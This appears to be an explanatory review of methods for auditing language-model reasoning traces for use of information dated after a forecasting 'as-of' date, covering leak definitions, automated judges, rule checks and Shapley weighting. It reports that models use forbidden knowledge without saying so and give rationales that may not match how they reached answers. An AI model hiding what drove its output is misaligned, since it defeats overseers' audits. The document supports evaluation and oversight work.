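# Auditing the reasoning traces of language models for use of information they were told to ignore

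## Why are language models told to ignore what they know, and why read their reasoning afterwards?

Researchers who want to measure how well a language model predicts the future often ask it about events that have already happened. If a model's training data include the news of 2024 and a researcher asks it who will win that year's US presidential election, the model can recall the answer. To get a forecast instead, the researcher tells it to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023, and to answer as an informed observer would have on that day. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the practice with this example.

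The instruction doesn't remove any information from the model, which still contains the result of the election, the course of the campaign and Joe Biden's withdrawal in July 2024. The researcher has to find out whether any of this influenced the forecast. The forecast alone can't show that, because a model can reach the same number through good judgement or by recalling what happened. So the researcher reads the model's written reasoning and looks for anything that nobody could have known on 1 January 2023.

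The *reasoning trace* is that text, or as much of it as the researcher is allowed to read. The *as-of date* is the date in the instruction. A *leak* is information that the researcher told the model to ignore but that reaches its reasoning or answer. For example, a remark in the trace that Biden had left the race would be a leak that an auditor could quote.

### Why evaluators test on past events

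In a *backtest*, a model forecasts events whose outcomes the evaluator already knows. The alternative is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Li and colleagues call this the gold standard, though years may pass before anyone can score the forecasts.

Even questions about the near future take time to resolve. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. They also ran the system on live prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs), drawing 250 open questions on each of seven nights in August 2025. By 26 August, 64 markets had closed. For the rest, they could compare the system only with the market price, which is itself a forecast rather than an outcome.

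A backtest gives a score the same day, and it also provides a training signal. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses rewards and penalties to train models to respect an as-of date, and this method needs a known outcome at every training step.

Evaluators could still get results quickly, without telling the model to ignore what it knows, if they chose past events that the model has never seen. These are events after its *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Alur and colleagues note that a single date is a simplification, but it is adequate here. The supply of such events is limited. The nine models that Li and colleagues tested have reported cutoffs from April 2024, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to January 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. To compare all nine fairly on unseen events, evaluators need questions that resolved after the latest of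 those dates, because some of the models may have learned the outcomes of earlier ones. The most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, so they have the fewest usable questions.

Zhang and Stadie faced the same shortage with a training cutoff about a year later. One of their models has a cutoff of about February 2026, and their paper dates from May 2026. For one of their tasks, predicting what an athlete earns after changing teams, they had 1,066 past contracts to train on but found only 26 from after the cutoff.

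A fixed set of forecasting questions also becomes less useful over time. Alur and colleagues give the example of a benchmark published in 2023 that asks who will win the 2024 election. Models trained later may have learned the result, in which case the question tests memory instead of forecasting. Writing new questions solves this only until the next generation of models. Telling models to ignore what they know is appealing because, if it worked, every well-documented event in history could be used as a test question.

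Zhang and Stadie explain that deleting later knowledge from a model works poorly for backtests because whether a fact is forbidden depends on the question. Biden's withdrawal, for example, is fair evidence for a forecast as of 1 October 2024 but a leak for one as of 1 January 2023, so no fixed list of facts to delete would work for every question. Developers could instead train a model only on data up to the as-of date, but they would need a separate model for each date, whereas an instruction to ignore later knowledge only adds a sentence to the prompt.

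### How much a leak is worth

Forecasting tests commonly score yes-or-no questions with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

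Good forecasters' scores differ little on this scale. On one set of questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting systems, Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 for their system and 0.1110 for the median of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They treat the two scores as statistically indistinguishable. If a system would score 0.111 without recalling any outcomes, but recalls the outcomes of 3% of the questions and scores close to zero on those, its average improves by about 0.0033 (0.03 × 0.111), nearly the whole gap between the two reported scores. A 3% leak rate can therefore decide a ranking, at least when the leaks reveal the outcome itself.

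Many leaks reveal less than that. GPT-5.1 has a reported training cutoff of September 2024, two months before the US presidential election. If it is asked to forecast the election as of January 2023, its training data would not include the winner but could include Biden's withdrawal. Knowing about the withdrawal would give a forecaster a considerable advantage over anyone actually forecasting in January 2023.

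### Remembered leaks and retrieved leaks

Later information can get into a forecast in two ways. A *remembered leak* comes from what the model learned in training, like the election result above. A *retrieved leak* comes from a search result or document the model receives during the task. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first parametric leakage and the second feature leakage. Other papers use the terms lookahead bias or foreknowledge bias.

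Retrieval matters because forecasting systems generally search the news before they answer. Alur and colleagues describe a system that must use only information available up to July 2024 to predict whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. It searches for "Google stock price analysis", a harmless query, but the search engine may return an article that reports what the price later did. This can happen even if the evaluator limits results to pages published by July, because search engines often misjudge when a page first appeared and publishers update old pages.

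Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, separated leaks through memory from leaks through search by using 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoff of all three models they tested, so that no model could remember an outcome. They then measured what share of the argument for each forecast rested on information from after the as-of date, giving more weight to the claims that moved the forecast most. With only an instruction and no search, the share was between 0.2% and 0.6%, which they attributed to invented claims that happened to carry late dates. With a date-filtered search, the share rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%, and the increase must have come from the search results because memory could not have supplied it.

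The rise from under 1% to over 16% may be overstated, because the measuring tool interprets vague dates in the way least favorable to the model. It counts a bare "2023" as 31 December 2023, for example, and a forecast built on news articles probably contains more dates for it to misread. I don't expect this to explain most of the rise.

The models were also tested on 1,942 older questions whose outcomes they could have seen in training. With the instruction but no search, the shares with leaks were 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% for the three models. These were mostly leaks from memory, and the figures include only leaks that appeared in what the models wrote.

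An instruction to ignore information from after the as-of date applies to both what a model remembers and what it retrieves, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore either. To obey it, the model has to work out which of its memories are later than that date, and Zhang and colleagues argue that models cannot do this reliably. A search filter blocks only retrieved leaks, and it misses some of them.

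An audit of the trace can find leaks from either route, but only after the fact and only if the model put them into words. Li and colleagues found that models kept an advantage on events they could remember even where their traces showed no sign of a leak. An auditor can also check the log of search results for retrieved leaks, but no such log exists for remembered ones, so the auditor could read about those only in the model's own text.

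### What the auditor is allowed to read

"Reading the reasoning" can mean reading the raw trace, the provider's summary of it, or a *rationale*, which is an explanation the model gives as part of its answer. In 2026, outside evaluators do not get the raw traces of the best-known commercial models.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. Programmers can get a summary written by a different model, though newer Claude models return it only on request. The response also includes the full reasoning, but it is encrypted, so an auditor can't read it.

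OpenAI similarly withholds its models' raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, according to *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period when GPT-5.5 was the company's recommended model. OpenAI does report how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the reasoning used, and charges for them. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer never sees. Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning, and only to programmers who switch them on.

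Two exceptions matter to auditors. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a separate field in which the Chinese developer's models return their chain of thought, the usual technical name for the reasoning text. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that whoever runs these models gets the raw text, while the models OpenAI hosts itself do not offer it.

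A summary of a model's reasoning is less useful to an auditor than the raw trace. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a summariser could reasonably leave out a passing mention of an event the model should have ignored because it happened too late. A leak that appears in a summary is still worth investigating, but the absence of leaks in a summary is weaker evidence than their absence in a raw trace. Summaries also make providers harder to compare. If DeepSeek's traces contain more leaks than Claude's summaries, the models may differ, or the summariser may have left out Claude's leaks.

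An evaluator can ask almost any model for a rationale. Zhang and Stadie require a numbered list of claims, each with the date of its source, followed by an argument that cites the claims by number, and then the prediction. A checking program compares each date with the as-of date and corrects dates that look implausible, since a model can put an early date on late news. Zhang and colleagues also use rationales, and note that their method therefore needs no access to a model's internals.

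The wording of the request can matter, because Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse prompts meant to elicit their internal reasoning in the answer. A request for evidence and sources may not count as such a prompt, but it is worth testing before running a thousand questions.

A model writes its rationale for a reader, as part of its answer, and may leave out things it considered while making the forecast. An audit that finds no rationale using information the models were told to ignore has checked only their explanations, which may not match how they reached their forecasts.

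### Why most audits are about dates

Evaluators also tell models to ignore hints in a prompt, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. They may also tell models to ignore private details in a file, such as an applicant's age, that should play no part in a recommendation. In separate experiments on hints, reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

The audit literature nevertheless deals mostly with dates, probably because a date gives auditors a boundary to check against. Zhang and colleagues count a claim as a leak if the earliest time the public could have known it or worked it out is later than the as-of date. If two auditors disagree about a claim, they can look up when the news broke.

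It is harder to tell whether a model has used a hint or a private detail. If the professor's note gives C as the answer and the model reaches C, it might have chosen C without the note. An auditor can search a trace for the applicant's age, but a remark about "long experience" might be based on either the age or the list of previous jobs, and the auditor has no archive to check.

Once the boundary is set, an audit has four steps. First, an automated reviewer, usually another language model, reads every trace and puts a *flag* on each one that may contain a leak. Second, people review a sample of the flagged traces and decide which flags are correct. Careful teams also sample the unflagged traces to find leaks the reviewer missed. Third, the evaluator uses those samples to estimate how many leaks the whole backtest contains. Finally, the evaluator decides whether to keep the score, recompute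 it without the affected questions, or discard the test. Alur and colleagues took all four steps, although they audited search results rather than a model's reasoning. They recomputed their score without the flagged items, found that it hardly changed, and kept it.

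## What counts as a violation in a reasoning trace?

If a forecast as of 1 January 2023 mentions that Biden left the race, it obviously contains a leak. Most sentences are harder to judge, and auditors will disagree about them unless they share a test. Zhang and colleagues test each factual claim in a rationale separately, by asking when the public could first have known it.

In their notation, K(t) is everything publicly known at time t, and it only grows. The earliest public date of a claim c is

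τ(c) = the earliest t at which c is in K(t) or follows from K(t).

The claim is a leak if τ(c) is later than the as-of date. The words "or follows from" mean that inferences from older facts don't count as leaks. For example, a forecaster in January 2023 could work out that Biden would turn 82 in November 2024, so a model with that as-of date may say so too.

Whether a claim is a leak depends on when the information became available, which can differ from the date the claim mentions. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Kevin Durant averaged 26.0 PPG in 2018-19" (points per game, in basketball). The season began in October 2018, but nobody could know the average until it ended in April 2019, so the claim is a leak in a forecast as of 1 January 2019. In a forecast as of January 2023, however, mentioning the date of the 2024 election is harmless because anyone could already have looked it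 up.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same test to tasks from *ExAnte* (2025), a benchmark in which models answer questions as if it were a past date.

### Seven types of claim

Zhang and colleagues sort claims into seven types, because for four of them the type alone decides the verdict and saves a search.

*Outcome* claims, which state the result the model is supposed to forecast, such as "The Court ruled 6-3", always leak. So do *consequence* claims, which describe what followed from that result, such as that a ruling became a landmark.

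*Background* claims ("Court has nine justices") and *definitions* ("GDP measures national output") never leak, because Zhang and colleagues treat them as timeless.

The reviewer has to search for the earliest public date for the other three types, which are *events* (a company shut down on 15 March), *measurements* (a share price was $150 on 1 January) and *publications* (a 2019 report gave revenue of $5 billion).

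Background is the least reliable of these categories. The US Supreme Court has had nine seats since 1869, so that example counts as background for any modern forecast. "The US Constitution does not protect a right to abortion" also reads like a textbook fact, but the Court adopted that position only on 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A reviewer who classifies the sentence as background won't check the date and will miss the leak.

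An invented case shows the types at work. A model forecasts *Harlan v. Ostrow County* as of 1 March 2024, and the Supreme Court rules on 20 June 2024. The model writes:

> A petitioner is the party that asks the Court to overturn a lower court's ruling, and the Court has nine justices. It heard argument in *Harlan* on 16 January 2024. A 2024 law review article found that landowners had won eight of the last ten such cases. In the term that began in October 2023, the Court reversed 71% of the rulings it reviewed. It ruled 6–3 for Harlan, and counties have since rewritten their permit rules. Harlan is therefore very likely to win.

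| Claim | Type | Earliest public date | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A petitioner asks the Court to overturn a ruling | Definition | Timeless | No |
| The Court has nine justices | Background | Timeless | No |
| The Court heard argument on 16 January | Event | 16 January 2024 | No |
| An article found eight wins in ten cases | Publication | Some time in 2024 | Depends on the search |
| The Court reversed 71% of rulings that term | Measurement | End of the term, summer 2024 | Yes |
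| The Court ruled 6–3 for Harlan | Outcome | 20 June 2024 | Yes |
| Counties rewrote their permit rules | Consequence | After 20 June 2024 | Yes |

An auditor is most likely to miss the reversal rate, because the only date in the sentence is October 2023. The last sentence of the rationale has no row in the table because it is a prediction, and Zhang and colleagues tell their reviewer to leave out predictions, judgments, speculation and statements of confidence.

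Three of the seven claims leak, or four if the article came out after 1 March. The trace counts as one violation either way. Papers report both counts by claim and counts by trace, and the two can look very different. In one of Zhang and colleagues' basketball forecasts, 2 of 19 claims (11%) leaked, but a count by trace would treat the whole trace as a violation. Ding and colleagues use the share of leaked claims as their score but mark a whole answer as wrong if any claim leaks.

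### Vague dates

If a reviewer searches for the law review article's date and finds only "2024", they need a rule for turning the year into a day. Zhang and colleagues chose the strict rule, which takes the last day of the period, so "Q3 2023" becomes 30 September 2023. A loose rule would take the first day.

The choice between the strict and loose readings matters only when the as-of date falls inside the period a claim mentions. Suppose a forecast as of 1 October 2023 mentions that a company opened a factory "in 2023". Under the strict reading, the reviewer flags the claim, wrongly if the factory opened in February. Under the loose reading, the reviewer accepts the claim even if the factory opened in November, after the as-of date.

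The strict reading suits an audit in which people check the flags, since they can dismiss a false flag but may never see an unflagged leak. It suits a published leak rate less well if the rate is based on unchecked flags, because every false flag counts as a leak.

Zhang and colleagues don't apply the strict reading throughout. When their reviewer looks up dates, it is told to date a state, such as "Company had X as of 2019", to the first day of the period. A reviewer that treated Durant's average as a state would date it to the start of the season, about six months before anyone could know it. Anyone who reuses the method should settle this point before comparing leak rates with theirs.

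### Plans and completed events

Forecasters need to know what other people have planned. In January 2023 they could say that there would be an election in November 2024, but not who would win it. Ding and colleagues include this distinction in their instructions to GPT-5.4, which produces examples for training other models. The instructions let an answer describe a later event as scheduled, planned or expected if people could have known that by the as-of date, but not report the event as completed.

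In one of their examples, the task is to give facts about the 2020 Summer Olympics as of 1 January 2020. GPT-5.4 accepts the statement that organisers had planned the opening ceremony for 24 July 2020. It rejects the statement that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", because that presents a future event as past.

The relay did not begin that day, because organisers called it off the same week when they postponed the Games. The model had probably put an old plan into the past tense. If so, the rejected sentence contains no information from after the as-of date. An auditor who counts it as a violation is recording a failure to keep to that date, which is worth knowing about but can't have helped a forecast.

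Wording can also hide a leak. "The opening ceremony is scheduled for 23 July 2021" describes a plan, but organisers chose that date only in March 2020, so the sentence is a leak if the model's cutoff is January 2020. The auditor has to check when the plan became public as well as how the model phrased it.

Official figures raise a similar problem. A model forecasting a basketball player's salary as of 15 June 2019 gave the league's salary cap for the coming season as $109.14 million. Zhang and colleagues' reviewer dated that figure to 1 July in this run and to 29 June in another, and flagged it both times. But another of their systems cited sources from September 2018 and May 2019 for a cap of $109 million, which suggests that a close projection was already public. The exact figure is a leak under the definition, but it gave the model almost no information that a forecaster in mid-June lacked.

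How strictly to treat mentions of planned events depends on the purpose of the check. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules in a study of forecasting with web search. Before the model sees any search results, a filter removes every result that mentions an event after the as-of date, including scheduled events and speculation. In a later audit of the results that got through, only a realized fact from after that date counts as a leak.

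The strict rule is defensible as a precaution, but it discards a lot of material. In a comparison of four models, the filter removed between 57% and 60% of the search results, including some harmless schedules. The looser rule is better for reasoning traces, because under the strict rule an auditor would count ordinary calendar knowledge as a violation.

### Outcomes that become public early

A claim about the outcome in a reasoning trace is not necessarily a leak if someone already knew the outcome by the as-of date. This can happen because evaluators usually set that date by counting back from a question's recorded resolution date, and the news sometimes breaks before the as-of date.

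One question in Ma and colleagues' test set asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June 2026, and models could use anything dated up to and including 7 June. GPT-5.3 Codex found a race report dated 7 June that named all three drivers, and it answered correctly.

The model did nothing wrong under the temporal definition, because the result was public within the permitted period, although the shortcut of treating every outcome claim as a leak would make this the clearest kind of violation. The evaluator should follow the definition and treat the question as faulty. Ma and colleagues kept the question in their results and reported the problem, reasoning that removing questions after reading the answers would change the set they were scoring.

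The Monaco case also depends on whether information from the as-of date itself is permitted. If the permitted period had ended on 6 June, the race report would have been forbidden. Zhang and colleagues' formula accepts a claim that became public on the as-of date. Their prompts instruct the model to use information from "before" the date in one version and "on or before" it in another.

*Dobbs* is a less clear-cut example. Zhang and colleagues asked for a forecast of the ruling as of 3 June 2022, three weeks before it was issued. Politico had published a draft of the majority opinion on 2 May, so a model could legitimately write that a draft would overturn *Roe v. Wade*. An auditor who flagged every statement about the result would wrongly count that one as a violation.

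People may also settle an outcome before they announce it. Judges, for example, may vote weeks before they publish a ruling. Ma and colleagues allow forecasts of such outcomes, which fits the definition because the test is when the public could know. Zhang and colleagues depart from the definition when they tell the reviewer how to look up dates, because they date decisions and signings by the day they occurred. If two companies sign a deal privately in May and announce it in July, a reviewer following that instruction would let a June forecast mention the deal.

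### Correct guesses and false facts

A model can correctly predict an outcome it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues exclude predictions from their check, so "the Court will probably rule 6–3" does not count as a leak, even if it turns out to be right.

Ding and colleagues take the opposite approach when they ask a model for the date of an event that happened after the as-of date, and count any correct answer as a leak. For example, they ask, as of 10 June 2018, when rescuers freed twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. The group did not enter the cave until later that month, so a model that answers 10 July 2018 almost certainly got the date from its training data.

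That inference is weaker when the as-of date is the day before the event. The question reveals that the event happens and the prompt supplies the date, which makes "tomorrow" an obvious guess. Ding and colleagues tested three gaps between the as-of date and the event:

| Model | Correct dates, 1-day gap | 14-day gap | 30-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
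| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

They attribute the higher rates at short gaps to models' weak sense of exactly where the boundary lies. Guessing would also make the rate fall as the gap grows, and I would want to rule it out before calling half of GPT-5.4's answers at a one-day gap leaks. Gemini's rate hardly falls, which looks much more like recall. A single correct answer to a yes-or-no question is hardly any evidence of a leak, because a random guess is right half the time.

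A claim can also be both late and false. In two forecasts as of 1 December 2019, a model gave the quarterly revenue of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, as $851.9 million and $896.5 million, so at least one figure must be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' reviewer flagged both because the company did not announce its results until 4 December.

Taken literally, the formula counts every false claim as a leak. A false claim never becomes public knowledge, so it has no earliest public date, and mathematicians conventionally treat the minimum of an empty set as infinite, which here means infinitely late. But Ding and colleagues classify a claim that neither earlier nor later evidence supports as inaccurate, not leaked. Their rule is better for an evaluator who wants to know how much foreknowledge improved a score, since an invented revenue figure gives no reliable advantage. A separate count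 of false claims about later events is still useful, because they show that the model disregarded the as-of date.

### Naming a fact in order to set it aside

Zhang and colleagues describe a leaked claim as one that "relies on" unavailable information, but their formula tests only whether the claim became public after the as-of date. It therefore can't distinguish relying on a fact from mentioning it. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "Biden withdrew in July 2024, but I have to answer as of January 2023, so I should leave that out." The formula counts the claim about Biden's withdrawal as leaked, even though the model may have done exactly what the evaluator asked.

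An answer that includes a fact the model was told to ignore is clearly a violation. Ding and colleagues asked for five facts about the actress Emma Watson as of 1 January 2011, and several answers included her 2014 appointment as a UN Women Goodwill Ambassador. Those answers would still have been violations if they had noted that the appointment came too late to count, because the request was for facts as of that date.

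In a reasoning trace, a model may need to name its memories in order to sort them by date. If auditors excuse every fact that the model labels as excluded, it could label a fact that way and still use it. If they ignore these labels, a model that sorts its memories openly will score worse than one that uses them without mentioning them. A sensible compromise is to record every mention as a leak and separately record whether later steps of the argument depend on it. Zhang and colleagues weight claims by their influence on the forecast, which is one attempt to measure that dependence.

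One of the answers about Watson also stated that, as of 2011, she "had not yet become a UN Women Goodwill Ambassador". This passes the date test because it was true and could be checked in 2011, but nobody at the time would have had a reason to write it.

### Evidence of knowledge that has no date

Zhang and colleagues call their seven types exhaustive, arguing that any factual assertion either became knowable at some point or doesn't depend on time. This is close to true by definition for factual assertions, except for falsehoods and background facts that can change. But a forecast also depends on choices that are not factual assertions.

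A model can use forbidden information to choose a *base rate*, which is how often similar events happened in the past. A model that forecasts as of January 2023 whether Biden will be his party's nominee could start from the many sitting presidents who sought and won renomination. It could also start from Harry Truman in 1952 and Lyndon Johnson in 1968, who both dropped out during the primaries. If the model picks Truman and Johnson because it was trained on news of Biden's withdrawal in July 2024, the leak is in the selection, even though every fact in the trace was public before January 2023.

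Emphasis can also depend on later knowledge. One of the Olympics statements that GPT-5.4 accepted was that the Games "were originally set to include 33 sports". The word "originally" suggests that the writer knew the plans had changed. In a stock forecast as of 1 December 2019, a model favoured the cybersecurity company Fortinet because of a "shift to remote work expected during the evaluation period". Zhang and colleagues discuss this as a sign that the model knew about the pandemic, and they are surely right. But the sentence states an expectation about the future, and their instructions tell the reviewer to skip such statements.

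The temporal definition works for *explicit leaks*, which an auditor can quote and date. *Implicit leaks* change the answer without the trace stating the forbidden fact. An auditor can note a strange base rate or a telling word as grounds for suspicion, but counting it as a leak would give up the definition's main advantage, which is that two people can check the same date.

Confidence is harder still to judge. Zhang and colleagues ran three forecasting set-ups on *Dobbs*, all using Claude Sonnet 4, and got probabilities of 65%, 75% and 85% that Mississippi would win, as it did. They found no leaked claims in any of the three rationales, and all 13 claims in one of them dated from between 1868 and 2020. They conclude that the forecasts were free of contamination and that the spread reflects legitimate uncertainty about the Court. But the model had very probably seen the ruling in training.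 A probability can't be dated the way a claim can, so checking the claims can't show whether memory of the ruling raised any of the three numbers.

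## How does an automated reviewer flag a trace?

A backtest can produce thousands of traces, far more than people can read, so a program reviews them first. Some programs apply fixed rules. Others have a language model judge the whole trace, or split the trace into claims and assign a date to each.

A forecast about Elon Musk shows how differently these designs can treat the same text. Zhang and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B model whether Musk would face sanctions for tweeting about a buyout of Tesla. The as-of date was 1 September 2018, and Musk settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 29 September. Of the seven claims in the model's rationale, three described events in August, including the tweet. The other four concerned the settlement and its $20 million fine, and the model dated three of those four to late August, before the as-of date.

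### Fixed rules

The simplest reviewer compares dates and searches for telltale wording. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, used one to check a forecasting system that collects web pages and estimates how strongly each supports each possible answer. Their program compared every page's timestamp with the question's cutoff, and searched for wording that gave the answer away or was typical of someone who already knew the result. It found no pages dated after the cutoff and no such wording.

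This check covered retrieved pages, not the model's reasoning. To prevent leaks from the models' training data, Chen and colleagues chose models whose training cutoffs came before the questions' dates.

The finding of no violations is weaker than it looks, because 190 of the benchmark's 347 tasks came from GAIA and BrowseComp. These are collections of research questions whose answers were already fixed, so a page that answers one of them isn't a leak. Only the other 157 tasks, from the forecasting benchmark FutureX, asked about events that were still undecided at the cutoff.

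A timestamp check can also miss pages that change after publication. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The service returned a price from 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. A reviewer that checks only a page's publication date could pass this result, but a rule that searches the text for dates after the cutoff would catch it.

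The same rule works less well on reasoning traces. It would flag a forecast made as of January 2023 for mentioning that the next presidential election is in November 2024. It would also pass the dates in the Musk rationale, because the model had put the settlement in August. A phrase rule might catch the words "the settlement required Musk to pay", but only if someone had put similar wording on the list.

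Rules are still worth running because they take little compute and give the same result every time. Before relying on a result that shows no leaks, an auditor can insert known leaks into a copy of the material and count how many the rules find.

### A language model that reads the whole trace

A language model can recognise leaks that a list of phrases would miss. Alur and colleagues publish the prompt they wrote for a language model judge. It includes the question, the as-of date, the date the question resolved and the correct answer, along with the forecasting model's name, probability, reasoning and the data it gathered. The judge can search the web to check when something became known.

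The prompt lists four signs of foreknowledge:

1. The reasoning refers to the actual outcome.
2. It describes events after the as-of date in the past tense.
3. It states what happened instead of what might happen.
4. It uses information that became available only after the question resolved.

The judge returns seven fields. Two are yes-or-no answers to whether the trace shows foreknowledge and whether the reasoning could be legitimate forecasting. The others are a confidence level (high, medium or low), exact quotes, an explanation of the quotes, a list of specific signs and a short overall assessment.

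The quotes are probably the most useful field, because a program can confirm that each one appears in the trace and a person can then read it in context. The two yes-or-no answers can conflict, so the auditor needs a rule for whether to flag a trace when the judge marks it as showing foreknowledge but also marks the reasoning as legitimate.

The order of the fields may also matter. The judge writes its verdict before the quotes, so unless it reasons first, it picks quotes to support a verdict it has already given. Asking for the quotes first would avoid this without lengthening the output.

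In the Musk case, this judge would probably succeed where a date rule fails. It has the information that the SEC did sanction him, and it can search for the date of the settlement. It can also detect evidence other than datable claims, such as the Fortinet forecast that predicted a shift to remote work before the pandemic.

However, the prompt focuses on the outcome and may miss leaks about earlier events. For example, if a forecast as of January 2023 mentions Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election, only the sign about past-tense language applies, because the withdrawal doesn't reveal who won. The closing instructions define foreknowledge as clear evidence of knowing the actual outcome, so the judge might not flag the mention.

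Alur and colleagues used the judge when they compared models inside their forecasting system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appeared to be the best, with a Brier score of 0.1076 against 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4. The judge then flagged foreknowledge in 17.09% of that model's news queries, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and they rejected the score. Human reviewers dismissed most of the judge's flags in a separate check, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

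### Telling the judge that the forecast was right

The judge's prompt begins with the statement that the forecast was very confident and turned out to be correct. Elsewhere in their report, Alur and colleagues describe a broader check, in which the judge looks for any knowledge from after the as-of date in search results and cited passages. It is therefore unclear whether they sent the judge only confident, correct forecasts. An evaluator who copies the prompt could easily send only those.

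That selection would miss many leaks. Knowing about Biden's withdrawal might move a forecast of a Republican victory from 0.45 to 0.55, which is better but still not confident. Even a model that knows the result may give a cautious probability, because models often hedge towards 0.5, as Alur and colleagues find.

The selected forecasts would also include many easy questions. One question in their report was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model answered 0.97, mainly because the record had stood for 14 years. The forecast was confident and correct, and needed no foreknowledge.

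Reviewing only successful forecasts is reasonable if the aim is to find the leaks that improved a score most, but it can't give a leak rate for the whole backtest. It also skews any score recomputed without the flagged forecasts, because those forecasts all scored well and removing them makes the system look worse even when the flags are false.

Knowing the outcome helps the judge recognise when a trace states the result, but it can also make a good prediction look like knowledge. In June 2019, for example, a forecaster who knew that the Brooklyn Nets were pursuing Kevin Durant could have predicted that he would join them. A judge who knows that he did may read the prediction as a leak.

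The judge's prompt includes an instruction not to penalise correct predictions. An auditor can test whether this instruction works by running the judge on the same traces with the true outcome, with a false outcome, and with no outcome. A person needs to look more closely at flags that appear only when the judge is given the true outcome.

### Splitting the text into claims

Zhang and colleagues use a reviewer that extracts the claims, dates them, estimates how much each one influenced the forecast, and combines the results into a single rate. They do this instead of asking one model for a verdict on the whole text.

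In one description of the extraction, Claude Sonnet 4 breaks the rationale into separate assertions. In the other, the program takes the numbered list of evidence that the forecasting model wrote. The second method would miss a late fact that appears only in the reasoning paragraph. The forecasting prompt forbids new facts in that paragraph, but models may not obey, since they include late facts even though the prompt forbids those too. A raw trace has no evidence list, so an auditor would need the first method to review it.

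The reviewer then sorts the claims by type. The latest version of the paper has nine types, adding states of affairs and comparisons to the seven described earlier. The type alone settles between 30% and 50% of claims, so sorting errors matter. In the Musk case, the reviewer labelled the three August events as timeless definitions and passed them without checking their dates, although under the paper's definitions they were events that needed a check. The error did no harm because the events had happened in August.

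For the remaining claims, a small Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, checks whether the forecasting model's date is plausible. If the date is implausible or missing, the program runs a web search and retrieves up to three results. Another model call picks the earliest reliable date from those results. This step changed the date of the Musk settlement from late August to 29 September, so the reviewer flagged the claim.

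The reviewer may not use search to check a false date that looks plausible. In a forecast of Durant's salary as of 23 June 2019, the model cited reports from "late June 2019" that he had agreed to a contract worth $164 million. Durant announced his move on 30 June. The full reviewer found the right date, but a version without search accepted the model's vague one.

A flagged claim can also be false, like the Synopsys revenue figures. In a forecast about a disability benefits appeal, *Hargress v. SSA*, the model wrote that the court had ruled on 11 January 2018. The court actually ruled on 27 February. The reviewer flagged the claim because both dates are later than the as-of date of 29 December 2017. Zhang and colleagues regard the forecast as recall of the ruling, but since the date is wrong, the model may instead have invented a ruling in a kind of case that claimants often lose.

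### Weighting claims by their influence

A leaked claim is more serious if it determines the forecast than if the forecast would have been much the same without it. Zhang and colleagues measure how much each claim contributes to the forecast with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who contributed to it.

If a model receives the claims one at a time and makes a new forecast after each, the forecast changes by some amount when a particular claim arrives. That amount depends on which claims came before it, so the method averages the change over every possible order.

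Suppose a model forecasts 0.50 with no claims, 0.80 with claim A alone, 0.60 with claim B alone, and 0.84 with both. If A comes first, it adds 0.30 and B adds 0.04. If B comes first, it adds 0.10 and A adds 0.24. The averages are 0.27 for A and 0.07 for B, which add up to the total change of 0.34.

A rationale with many claims has too many subsets to try them all. Fifteen claims, for example, form 32,768 subsets. Zhang and colleagues try every subset when a rationale has eight claims or fewer, and otherwise estimate the values from a sample of at most 1,200 subsets.

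The Shapley-weighted leakage rate is then

weighted rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is a leak and 0 if it is not. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so that a claim that lowers the forecast counts as much as one that raises it.

Take a rationale with four claims:

| Claim | Influence | Leaked? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | Yes |
| B | 0.15 | No |
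| C | 0.10 | No |
| D | 0.05 | Yes |

Two of the four claims leaked, so the plain leakage rate is 50%. The leaked claims account for 0.35 of a total influence of 0.60, which gives a weighted rate of 58%. Weighting can also lower the rate. In the Musk rationale, four of the seven claims leaked (57%), but the weighted rate was 46%.

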